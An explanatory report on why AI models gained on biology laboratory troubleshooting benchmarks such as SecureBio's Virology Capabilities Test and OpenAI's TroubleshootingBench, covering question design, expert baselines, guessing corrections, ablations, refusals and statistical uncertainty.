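# Why AI models got better at laboratory troubleshooting: images, web browsing or reasoning

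## What a troubleshooting question demands and how to tell what helps a model answer it

Laboratory troubleshooting means finding out why an experiment failed and what to change before trying again. Biologists spend much of their week on it. Since 2024, AI developers and outside evaluators have also used it to test general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model a written account of a failed experiment, often with a photograph or figure, and compare its score with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions. Models have overtaken expert virologists on one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 practical questions from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. A model that can troubleshoot experiments is useful to honest researchers, but it also worries people who study the misuse of biology.

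It is harder to say why the scores rose. Models got better at reading images, began to search the web and reason at length before answering, and learned more in training. Several of these often changed between one model and the next, so a higher score alone does not show which of them helped.

### What protocols leave out

In a wet lab, people handle chemicals and living material such as cells. They work from protocols, which are recipes that list materials, amounts, temperatures and times in order. Addgene's *Bacterial Transformation*, a protocol for putting new DNA into bacteria, has nine steps, one of which is to stand the tube in a 42 °C water bath for 30 to 60 seconds.

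An experiment can fail even when the researcher follows the protocol. Yet PhD students rarely receive formal training in troubleshooting, according to Partipilo, Gao and colleagues (2024) in *Teaching troubleshooting skills to graduate students*. These researchers run meetings at the University of Texas at Austin where a leader describes a hypothetical failed experiment and the group proposes further experiments until it finds the cause. One session concerned a test of how many cells survive contact with a clump of protein. The readings were too high and varied widely. The group discussed controls and growing conditions until someone who had run such tests before identified the cause: the researcher was sucking up cells along with the liquid when washing them. Participants then mimed the correct technique, which is to remove the liquid slowly with the pipette against the wall of the well.

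This is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and rarely write down. Teytelman, Stoliartchouk and colleagues (2016) observed in *Protocols.io* that it often stays inside the group that developed a method because it is too detailed for the methods section of an article. *The Protocol Gap* points out that even the words "phosphate buffer" leave open the acidity, the concentration and the exact composition. In *Practicing virology*, the plant scientists Scholthof, Washington and colleagues (2022) describe how such gaps hampered their attempt to repeat a "simple" 1934 experiment in which pepper plants shed leaves infected with a plant virus. They had to guess at the soil, the light and the abrasive, and managed only a partial replication.

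Looking at a result also takes practice. Scholthof and colleagues describe a 1911 study in which fifteen trained observers sorted the same 532 maize kernels by colour and shape and disagreed on the counts.

A model trained largely on text can have some of this knowledge partly because "tacit" is a matter of degree. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says that its tacit-knowledge questions require tracking down papers' authors or knowing people in the field, and that only people who have tried the protocol know the answers to its troubleshooting questions. But somebody had to put each answer into words to make the test, and others may have done so before, in a forum or a troubleshooting table. A model may also work out an answer from general principles. Written tests can't measure manual skill, such as pipetting, so researchers also run trials that measure uplift, which is how much better people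 do a task with an AI model than without it.

### One question, taken apart

In an invented example, a student wants a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* to take up a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, carrying a gene that protects bacteria against the antibiotic kanamycin. She mixes the plasmid with the bacteria, warms them briefly, and spreads them on a plate of nutrient jelly that contains an antibiotic, so that only bacteria with a protective gene grow into visible dots called colonies. She also runs a positive control, a sample that should work, by treating the same bacteria the same way with a proven plasmid that protects against ampicillin. The next morning she writes that her plasmid gave no colonies, attaches a photograph of both plates, and asks what to change.

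*Seeing* comes first. The photograph shows one bare plate and one with a couple of hundred colonies. Both lids carry the handwritten letters "Amp".

Answering also requires *knowing* what can leave a plate without colonies. iGEM's *Transformation Troubleshooting*, a help page from the student competition in genetic engineering, lists bacteria that take up DNA poorly, the wrong antibiotic or antibiotic concentration, cells thawed more than once, too little DNA and a badly timed heat shock. Addgene advises anyone who gets no colonies to check that the antibiotic matches the plasmid's resistance gene.

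The last step is *inferring* which cause fits. The control grew, so the bacteria, the heat shock and the strength of the antibiotic were all good enough. The lids are labeled ampicillin, but the student's plasmid protects only against kanamycin, so any bacteria that took it up died. She should repeat the experiment on kanamycin plates. She may also have used too little DNA, but the mismatch between plasmid and antibiotic would have left the plate bare however much she used. If the control plate had also been bare, the mismatch could not have explained that, and she would have had reason to suspect the bacteria or the heat shock instead.

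The same steps apply to a gel, a slab that sorts DNA by length so that a successful copying reaction shows up as a bright band. A missing band can have many causes, and *Type VI secretion system-mediated bacterial antagonism in the classroom* lists a forgotten reagent, too much starting material and wrong machine settings. Here too, the control helps narrow down the cause. *Dietary DNA Metabarcoding From Animal Fecal Samples* explains that if the control fails along with the samples, the fault lies in the reaction. If only the samples fail, something in them may be blocking the reaction, and mixing control DNA into a sample will test that.

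Some questions that come with an image can be answered without it. The photograph in the plate question matters only because the student typed so little. If she had written that the control grew and that both plates contained ampicillin, a model could have answered without the photograph.

### Four candidate explanations

Each of the four possible explanations for the rise in scores relates to these steps. For a question with a photograph, the most obvious is image perception. Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, may have become better at noticing the colonies and reading the lids.

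Knowledge stored in training would help with the list of causes. So would browsing, which means letting the model search and read the web while it answers, because it could find the list on iGEM's page. Browsing also risks contamination, which means that a score is inflated because the model has seen the test's questions or answers or can look them up.

Reasoning most directly affects the inference. A model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to work through long chains of thought using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The reasoning budget is how much computation a model may use on a question. Developers can adjust it, and the setting matters when interpreting their results. OpenAI, for example, runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and its safety tests at the lowest settings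 it deploys.

The steps and candidates do not match exactly, however. A long chain of thought may help a model recall a rare cause or re-examine what the picture shows. Test designers can measure some of the abilities separately. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, includes questions about scientific figures in three variants. The model gets an image of the figure, a PDF of the whole paper, or nothing, in which case it must find the paper itself. A model that does well with the image but badly with nothing has trouble finding the figure, and getting better at reading images would not fix that.

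### Why scores in different formats do not compare

Troubleshooting questions come in three formats. In a single-select question, the model must pick the one right option. In a multi-select question, it must pick every right option and no wrong ones. In an open-ended question, it gets no options and writes its own answer.

A blind guess on a single-select question with four options is right 25% of the time. On a multi-select question with five statements, a guesser who tosses a coin for each gets all five right with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3.1%. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gives the same figure for five yes-or-no judgements under all-or-nothing marking. The score from guessing also depends on the marking rule. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, gives partial credit for each correct statement, so the same guesser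 averages 50%.

A standard correction rescales the score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect record earns 1:

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Here s is the raw score and c is the score expected from guessing. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art, uses this formula for single-select questions whose number of options varies.

Suppose a model answers a single-select question with four options many times and is right 55% of the time. Its corrected score is (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40. On a multi-select question with five statements, it is right 42% of the time, and its corrected score is (0.42 − 0.031) / (1 − 0.031), also about 0.40. The 13-point gap between the raw scores comes entirely from guessing.

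The correction removes only the effect of luck. Options also give hints, since a student who would never have thought of the antibiotic may recognise it in a list. In an open-ended question, c is close to zero and there are no such hints, but a person or model has to judge whether a freely worded answer is right. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, an older set about faulty protocols, as open-ended ones because that made them "harder and more realistic". In tests by EPRI (2026), the electric-power research institute, accuracy was about 27 percentage points lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

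That drop can't be used to predict the drop in biology, because the questions may differ in difficulty. In Laurent and colleagues' protocol questions, experts insert an error into a protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, describe the bad result, and ask which single error would cause it. Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on the new tasks than on the older LAB-Bench. However, the new tasks both replaced multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones and used longer, more complex protocols, so it is impossible to tell from the total drop how much came from removing the answer options.

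### Taking one component away

When several components could explain a model's score, an ablation separates their effects by removing one and keeping the rest fixed. The removed component's effect is the score with it minus the score without it. In an image-removal test, for example, the model gets the question without its image.

The measured effect of a search tool depends partly on the instructions that come with it, so it is hard to test the tool while keeping everything else fixed. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool that fetches life-science evidence for a model, tested on LAB-Bench questions with and without the tool. The developers used the same question template both times, but the version with the tool also needed an instruction on how to treat the evidence. At first they told the model to rely on the evidence alone. Whenever the search returned something off-topic, the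 model picked the option "Insufficient information to answer the question", and accuracy did not improve. They then loosened the instruction, which let the model fall back on what it had learned in training.

The effect of one component can also depend on another. For example, a hypothetical model could take the same test four times, once for each combination of images shown or removed and reasoning on or off. Each run has a two-digit label, with the first digit for images and the second for reasoning.

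| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 30% (S00) | 38% (S01) |
| Images shown | 30% (S10) | 52% (S11) |

Images add nothing with reasoning off (30 − 30 = 0) and 14 points with reasoning on (52 − 38 = 14). The interaction of the two components is S11 − S10 − S01 + S00, or 52 − 30 − 38 + 30 = 14 points. It measures how much more the two add together than the sum of what each adds alone. An interaction of zero would mean each contributes the same whether or not the other is present.

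In this table, how much of the 22-point gain came from images depends on whether images or reasoning is switched on first. Switching on images first adds nothing, but switching them on after reasoning adds 14 points. An evaluator who ran only two of the four conditions could not discover this.

Ablating only the new model can also mislead evaluators about why it improved. If it loses 14 points without its images, it was using them, but an older model may have lost 14 points too, and better perception would then be a poor explanation of the gain between the two. The same formula handles this if "new model" replaces "reasoning on", and the interaction is then the growth in what images contribute. Stored knowledge is harder to isolate because evaluators can't switch it off. They mostly have to infer its share from the score that remains without the images, the web and the long chain of thought.

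### How large a difference has to be

A test is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures this wobble. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. For 322 questions and a score of 50% it comes to √(0.25 / 322), or about 2.8 percentage points. For 108 questions and a score of 37% it is √(0.2331 / 108), about 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, so the 37% stands for anything from roughly 28% to 46%. Web search added only about 2 to 4% in EPRI's tests, and 108 questions could easily miss an effect of that size.

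Running two conditions on the same questions allows a paired comparison, which is more precise because differences in question difficulty cancel out. Suppose that, on a set of 322 questions, showing the images turns 40 wrong answers into right ones and 21 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 19 questions or 5.9 points. If the two scores were near 50% and came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points, and the interval would run from about −2 to 14. The paired calculation uses only the change on each question, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points and an interval from about 1 to 11, excluding zero.

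A model's answers also vary from one try to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) analyzes a 164-question coding test, where averaging over repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to 1 or 2.

The simple formula can also make a test look more precise than it is, because it assumes that the questions are independent. Troubleshooting questions often come in groups, as in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions on each of 52 protocols. A model that misinterprets a protocol may miss all three, so the 156 questions provide less information than 156 independent ones would. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage.

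## Scores of AI models and expert virologists on the same questions

The claim that AI models troubleshoot better than virologists rests largely on the VCT. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the VCT as the best known of SecureBio's tests, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited in documents about major releases or risk management. What the comparison with experts shows depends on how SecureBio chose the questions, which experts answered them and how it marked the answers.

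### How SecureBio built the test

The developers wanted questions that a virologist would take to a colleague after a quick search had failed. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how they recruited question writers by email and by talking to dozens of virologists at a conference. Each writer needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. The 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work.

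Other experts then reviewed and edited every question, and the writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. Finally, people without the expertise tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, less than two-thirds of those submitted.

This last filter makes the test hard to pass by simple searching. Some of the remaining answers may still be on the web, since the filter shows only that these particular non-experts failed to find them. A model that searches better, or whose training data included an obscure forum thread, may still produce one of those answers.

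The questions cover "dual-use" virology methods and closely related ones. Dual-use methods serve vaccine research but could also help someone cause harm. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

SecureBio prefers the multi-select format with all-or-nothing marking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question describes a laboratory scenario in detail, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. Even with four statements, a random guess is right only 6% of the time.

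### The expert baseline and the 2025 results

A virologist who has spent years on one set of methods may never have used another, so SecureBio asked the experts which areas they knew best and gave each a matching subset of the questions. The experts, of whom there were 36 according to OpenAI, could use the internet and averaged 22.1%.

The experts declared their own specialties, so some may have overrated themselves. Even so, answering only questions in those specialties gives them an advantage over the models, whose headline scores cover all 322 questions. Subtracting the experts' 22.1% from a model's total therefore compares results on different sets of questions. SecureBio's percentiles are fairer because they compare each expert's score with the model's score on the same questions.

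In the 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the experts on their own subsets of the questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and reached the 81st percentile. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and reached the 75th. In a group of 36 experts, those percentiles correspond to doing better than about 34, 29 and 27 people.

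Developers have since used the experts' scores to set different thresholds. Anthropic calls a model's performance notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It rounded this figure up from 30.8%, the score at the 78th percentile. All three of the 2025 models meet both thresholds.

### Scores in 2026

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. It outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organizations in June, also outscored every expert. It scored about 54% without Codex, a coding harness that lets it run code and use tools, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

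OpenAI and SecureBio each ran the test on GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. SecureBio measured a score of 57.8%, the highest it had seen. Anthropic runs the test on its own models and has reported similar scores for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1.

| Who answered | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own specialties | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
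| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without Codex | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% (59% in older set-up) | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% (56% in older set-up) | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
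| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version | 57.8% | SecureBio, as reported by OpenAI |

The table does not establish which of the top models is best. Anthropic recently changed its set-up so that newer models could use their settings for thinking and effort. Mythos 5 leads Opus 5 by four points in the new set-up and trails it by three in the old one, although neither model changed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

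Sampling error alone could also explain gaps of this size. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, based on at least ten runs. A margin this narrow can only reflect variation between runs, and it leaves out the standard error of about 2.8 points that comes from the choice of questions.

The rise since 2025 is too large to dismiss in this way. Between o3 and Astra, scores in SecureBio's own tests rose by 14 points, the equivalent of 45 questions. Differences in set-up may explain some of that rise, so SecureBio now also publishes a dashboard of scores all computed with the same standard procedure and settings.

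### How refusals change a score

Developers train their models to decline some questions about hazardous biology, and evaluators count these refusals differently. OpenAI reports a score of 55.78% for Astra, and an upper bound of 63.11% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The difference implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions, or roughly 24. SecureBio excludes refused questions and reports the percentage correct among the rest, which for the same answers would give 55.78 / (100 − 7.33), or about 60%.

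The VCT scores are evidence of what the models can do with few or no safeguards, not of what an ordinary user would get. SecureBio tested the OpenAI models with the company's biological content filters switched off. Anthropic took several of its scores on hazardous biology from a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. For public use, Anthropic added filters against weapons-related misuse to Claude Fable 5, a model closely related to Mythos 5.

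### OpenAI's 350 questions and its two human baselines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions, also from SecureBio, rather than the 322. OpenAI calls the 350 questions "fully held-out", meaning that it keeps them out of the model's training. By the time of Astra, it had switched to the 322 questions and SecureBio's preferred marking, so a chart combining OpenAI's scores from both cards would mix two tests.

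OpenAI has also quoted two human baselines for its virology questions, 40% and 22.1%. The 22.1% figure is the average score of SecureBio's experts on questions in their own specialties, using the multi-select format with all-or-nothing marking. OpenAI called it a median in the GPT-5.5 card and a mean in the Astra card. SecureBio's announcement supports the mean.

The 40% most likely belongs to a single-select version. The correction for guessing shows that the two figures could reflect much the same ability. If the single-select questions had four options, 40% becomes

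(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

and for multi-select questions with five statements, 22.1% becomes

(0.221 − 0.031) / (1 − 0.031) ≈ 0.20

The match is suggestive but not conclusive, because the numbers of options are assumptions and different people may have taken the two versions. Astra's score of 55.8% comes from multi-select questions, so the right baseline is 22.1%. Astra scored 34 points above that baseline but only 16 above the other.

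### What "beating experts" means

An average of 22.1% sounds as though the experts barely knew their own field. Much of that impression comes from the marking. Suppose that every question has seven statements, and that a person or model judges each one correctly with the same probability q, regardless of the others. The expected score is then q⁷, and it is possible to work backwards from the score to q:

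| | Score on whole questions | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 22.1% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 92% |

On these simplified assumptions, an expert misjudges about one statement in five and Astra about one in twelve. Astra is still clearly better, but the experts look far more competent than their headline score suggests, and a modest gain in accuracy on each statement produces a large gain in the score on whole questions.

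A small minority of virologists could still outscore a model that beat all 36 experts, because the group is small. If 8% of comparable virologists could beat the model, a random group of 36 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Individual experts' scores are also imprecise, because each expert answered only a subset of the questions. If a subset held 20 questions, the score of an expert whose true ability was 22% would have a standard error of about 9 points. On World Class Bio, another of SecureBio's tests, the only expert who stayed ahead of GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions in their own field.

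The experts also worked without the help they would normally seek from colleagues. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement recalls that troubleshooting during a PhD often meant showing pictures of cells or gels to several colleagues who had each spent years on some variation of the technique. The 22.1% score is for specialists working alone, and a laboratory group that discussed the questions might do much better.

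A high score may not carry over to the laboratory, and Mueller and Donoughe call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question. In 2025, SecureBio asked some of the VCT's participants whether a model this good would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using such models at work.

### Do models reproduce the consensus of many specialists?

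SecureBio's explanation for the results starts with how it made the answer key. Each answer is a solution that a few virologists agreed on. Individual experts often miss that consensus, while the leading models are good at finding it. SecureBio infers that the training data contain a strong record of what specialists collectively think, scattered across papers, online forums and patents. In its view, a model that has absorbed this record provides something like "the wisdom of the crowd".

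Pooling experts' answers could raise their scores a lot. If each expert on a panel judged 81% of statements correctly, like the expert in the table above, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time with three experts and about 95% with five. On questions with seven statements, the panel of three would score about 50% and the panel of five nearly 70%. The best models score 55% to 59%, between the two panels.

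Real panels would gain less, because experts who trained on the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes. Still, pooled answers would be a useful second baseline for the VCT. OpenAI already uses a pooled baseline for a different test, its 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It takes the most common expert answer to each question, which gives a baseline of 80%.

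SecureBio attributes the models' performance mostly to knowledge from training, but adds that extensive reasoning and web search strengthen them further. This is an interpretation, and the scores also fit other explanations. A model that works out an answer from general principles will also agree with the consensus wherever the consensus is right. A model might also pick up hints from the wording of the statements, which would help it answer a multi-select question but not troubleshoot a failed experiment.

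These accounts predict different answers when the expert consensus is wrong. A model that only repeats what specialists say should make the same mistake, but one that reasons independently should sometimes contradict the answer key.

### When models dispute the answer key

During its 2025 tests, SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. This made the developers wonder how to measure progress in areas where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

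When several models give the same answer and the experts give a different one, the experts may have made a mistake. The question may also have been ambiguous, or the experts' answer may be correct for one cell line and wrong for another. The models may also share an error. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. An experiment could settle some of these disputes. Another panel of experts, who had not seen the original answer, could at least show how firm the consensus was.

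A few errors in the answer key make little difference when models score around 50%, but they matter more as scores rise. All-or-nothing marking increases their effect, because one wrongly labeled statement makes the answer to the whole question wrong. If 2% of the statements in the key were wrong and each question had seven statements, about 13% of the questions would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.13). A model that judged every statement correctly would then score about 87%, and a model that reproduced the experts' mistakes as well as their correct answers could score higher.

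### What a total score leaves open

Even with a perfect key, nobody can tell from a total which ability produced it. Of the 322 questions, 221 contain an image and 101 consist only of text, so the total is a weighted average:

total = (221 × score on image questions + 101 × score on text questions) / 322

The 14-point rise from o3 to Astra is equivalent to 45 more correct answers. If all 45 were on image questions, the image score would have risen by about 20 points and the text score would not have changed. If all 45 were on text questions, the text score would have risen by about 45 points. A rise of 14 points on both kinds would produce the same total. Splitting the total into image and text scores would narrow the possibilities, and SecureBio reports the text-only questions separately.

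Even with the split, it would often be unclear why a model got a question wrong, because a model that misses a faint band in a photograph and one that sees the band but cannot explain it would both score zero.

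## Gains on troubleshooting questions that have no image

Leading models now outscore experts on most troubleshooting tests that contain no images. The exception is an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, where the best experts still lead. If better image perception had driven most of the rise in scores, models should have gained far less on tests without images.

### The VCT's text-only questions

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on the VCT's 101 text-only questions for four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta wanted to know whether releasing its Code World Model, which writes and analyses computer code, would add to the biological risk from models already available.

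| Who answered | Score on the 101 text-only questions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 40.7% | 32% to 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 27.3% | 20% to 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 25.7% | 18% to 34% |
| Code World Model (Meta) | 23.8% | 18% to 30% |
| Expert virologists | 22% | none given |

Only gpt-oss-120b clearly beat the expert virologists. The other three models roughly matched them, which is still surprising because two of those models are built for programming and the virologists answered questions from their own fields.

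Newer open-weight models do much better. SecureBio released a revised VCT in July 2026 with 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on those 107. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored highest, at 56.4%. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and the experts scored 21.1%. The models had no tools, so unlike the experts, they could not search the web.

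Comparing each model's text-only score with its score on the full test would help, but Meta and Reflection left out the image questions, so their results don't include both scores. SecureBio charted GPT-5.5's text-only result separately, but its written findings concern the full test, on which the model scored 52.0%. Experts averaged 22.1% on the full original test and 21.1% on the text-only part of the revised one, so they apparently found the questions without images about as hard as the rest.

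Even a complete set of paired scores would not amount to an ablation, because the questions with images are not the same questions as those without. A virologist would attach a photograph to a question about the appearance of a cell culture, but not to one about a storage temperature. The two groups therefore differ in topic, and probably in difficulty for a model, even if experts find them equally hard.

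The gap between a model's scores on text and image questions doesn't measure the effect of poor image perception, because the subject matter may also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 60% on text questions and 50% on image questions, and someone replaces every photograph with a perfect written description. If the score on the image questions rose only to 52%, poor perception would account for 2 points of the gap and harder subject matter for the other 8. If it rose to 65%, poor perception would have lowered the score by 15 points, and the subject matter would be easier than that of the text questions.

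Models can beat experts by a wide margin on the VCT's text-only questions. But the sample is small, at 101 or 107 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. All the questions also come from one field.

### Routine molecular biology

SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers work that is more routine. A panel of experts identified methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as putting DNA into bacteria, cutting DNA with enzymes and detecting proteins by western blotting. Specialists with PhDs then wrote and reviewed 200 questions without images. The test uses the same format and marking as the VCT.

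GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and outscored every expert who took the test, according to SecureBio. The expert baseline is 33%, which Meta describes as the median score of biologists on questions relevant to their expertise. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached about 60% without the Codex harness. Two open-weight models scored nearly as high in Reflection's measurements, with 59.3% for Kimi K3 and 59% for Qwen 3.8 Max. The weakest of the 13 models Reflection tested scored 43.2%, 10 points above the expert baseline.

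These results matter because the MBCT is the closest of SecureBio's tests to everyday troubleshooting, such as the plate without colonies described earlier. They also suggest that the models' lead depends partly on how specialised the questions are. GPT-5.5 was about 30 points ahead of the expert baseline on the full VCT and 23 points ahead on the MBCT. The lead was smaller on the MBCT because the experts scored 11 points higher there than on the VCT, while GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher. Biologists are more likely to have personal experience of common laboratory methods.

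Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the MBCT questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test. This makes the comparison unreliable, because the questions a model answers are not a random sample. For example, a model that refused 110 of the 200 questions and got 55 of the remaining 90 right would score 61% if refusals were excluded and 27.5% if they counted as errors. If the refused questions were the hardest, the 61% would overstate what the model knows about the whole subject. GPT-5.5 refused no questions, so its score does not have this problem.

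### Laboratory work with human pathogens

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 text-only questions in the same format. It covers practical laboratory knowledge about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. Experts wrote and checked the questions. The baseline is 31%, which Reflection describes as higher than the median score of specialists on questions in their own areas.

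GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, again above every expert tested, and refused almost no questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 66.5% and 65.9% in the results that OpenAI published with Astra. With 100 questions, the standard error is almost 5 points, so none of these models has a clear lead. The top five open-weight models in Reflection's comparison scored between 60% and 61%, also too close to separate, and all 13 beat the expert baseline.

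Refusals distort scores on this test even more than on the MBCT. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. On a test of 100 questions, that leaves fewer than ten answers from Opus 4.

The statements listed in all three SecureBio tests can also give hints. The experts saw the same statements, but models may be better at exploiting the hints. Tests with open-ended answers avoid this problem.

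### Unpublished protocols in TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test hands-on knowledge that nobody can look up. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, including the equipment, the reagents and every step. Any protocol adapted from a publication had to differ significantly from it in several steps. For each protocol, the scientist invented three realistic mistakes, such as breaking up a sample poorly, and described the failure each would cause. Other experts reviewed the resulting 156 questions.

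The person or model taking the test must explain the failure and how to correct it in a short written answer. OpenAI's threshold is 36.4%, the 80th percentile of scores from twelve other scientists with PhDs. GPT-5.5 scored 44.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

GPT-5.5 had no list of answers to choose from, and it can't have found these exact protocols in its training data or on the web, because they are unpublished. It must have succeeded by applying more general knowledge to an unfamiliar procedure, although some of the adapted protocols may still resemble their published originals.

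GPT-5.5's lead is less certain than it looks. If the 156 questions are treated as independent, the standard error is about 4 points and the 95% interval runs from 36% to 52%, with its lower end just reaching the expert threshold. The true interval is probably wider because the questions come in groups of three. The threshold is also uncertain because one different scientist among the 12 could have moved it. OpenAI's description does not mention matching the scientists to questions in their specialties, as SecureBio does. If a protein engineer had to troubleshoot virology protocols, for example, the threshold may understate what a specialist could do.

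Later scores of 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.4% for Astra support the finding. Astra's score rises to 63.5% if refusals count as correct, which implies that it refused about 15% of the questions (23) and answered 57% of the rest correctly. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its refusal-adjusted scores to safety training rather than new ability, so the 63.5% does not prove a sudden gain.

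OpenAI suspects that the benchmark is nearing saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. The best models still fail half the questions, but scores can level off well below 100% if some reference answers are wrong or allow only one of several reasonable fixes. OpenAI's evidence is not entirely consistent. When it released Sol, it wrote that the model had scored lower than GPT-5.5, but Sol's 48.0% is higher than the 44.1% OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5 a month earlier. OpenAI may have compared Sol with a different run or version of GPT-5.5, and a difference of 4 points could also be noise.

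### ProtocolQA, where the best experts still lead

ProtocolQA also consists of faulty protocols, but its developers made them by inserting what OpenAI calls "egregious errors" into common published protocols. Each question describes the result of following the altered protocol and asks how to fix it. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience for the open-ended version, which has 108 questions. GPT-5.5 scored 37.3%, below both the 42% OpenAI has given for the median scientist and the 54% it uses as its threshold.

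| | TroubleshootingBench | Open-ended ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert threshold | 36.4% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.1% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct | 63.5% | 45.4% |

None of the newer models has reached the 54% threshold, which requires about 58 correct answers. Astra averaged about 45, and counting its refusals as correct would raise that only to 49. Sampling error can't easily explain the shortfall, because the top of Astra's 95% interval is about 51%. But it could explain the gap between the models and the median scientist, who scored 42%. GPT-5.5's interval of 28% to 46% includes that median, and Sol and Astra scored within two points of it. Current models seem to troubleshoot these protocols about as well as a typical PhD scientist, and worse than the best ones.

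That is still far from outscoring every expert, which GPT-5.5 did on the VCT, the MBCT and the HPCT. Several features of ProtocolQA might explain the difference.

The open-ended format can't fully explain why models trail experts on ProtocolQA. TroubleshootingBench is also open-ended, and models pass its expert threshold. World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, is open-ended too, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on its 96 text-only questions, while the biologists averaged below 14%. Models have also trailed experts on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. Meta gave its four open-weight models 82 questions from that version, and all four scored below the human experts. Those models are weaker than GPT-5.5, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that something about the questions themselves favours people.

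Strict grading could lower models' scores by rejecting sensible answers that differ from the expected one. Presumably the scientists' answers went through the same grading, so strictness would explain why models score lower only if it hurt models more. It might, because a model may list five possible causes where a scientist commits to one. A grader may then mark the list wrong for being vague or right for including the correct cause. OpenAI does not explain in its description of the test how graders treat such answers. Biologists could test this explanation by regrading a sample of the rejected answers without knowing which came from models.

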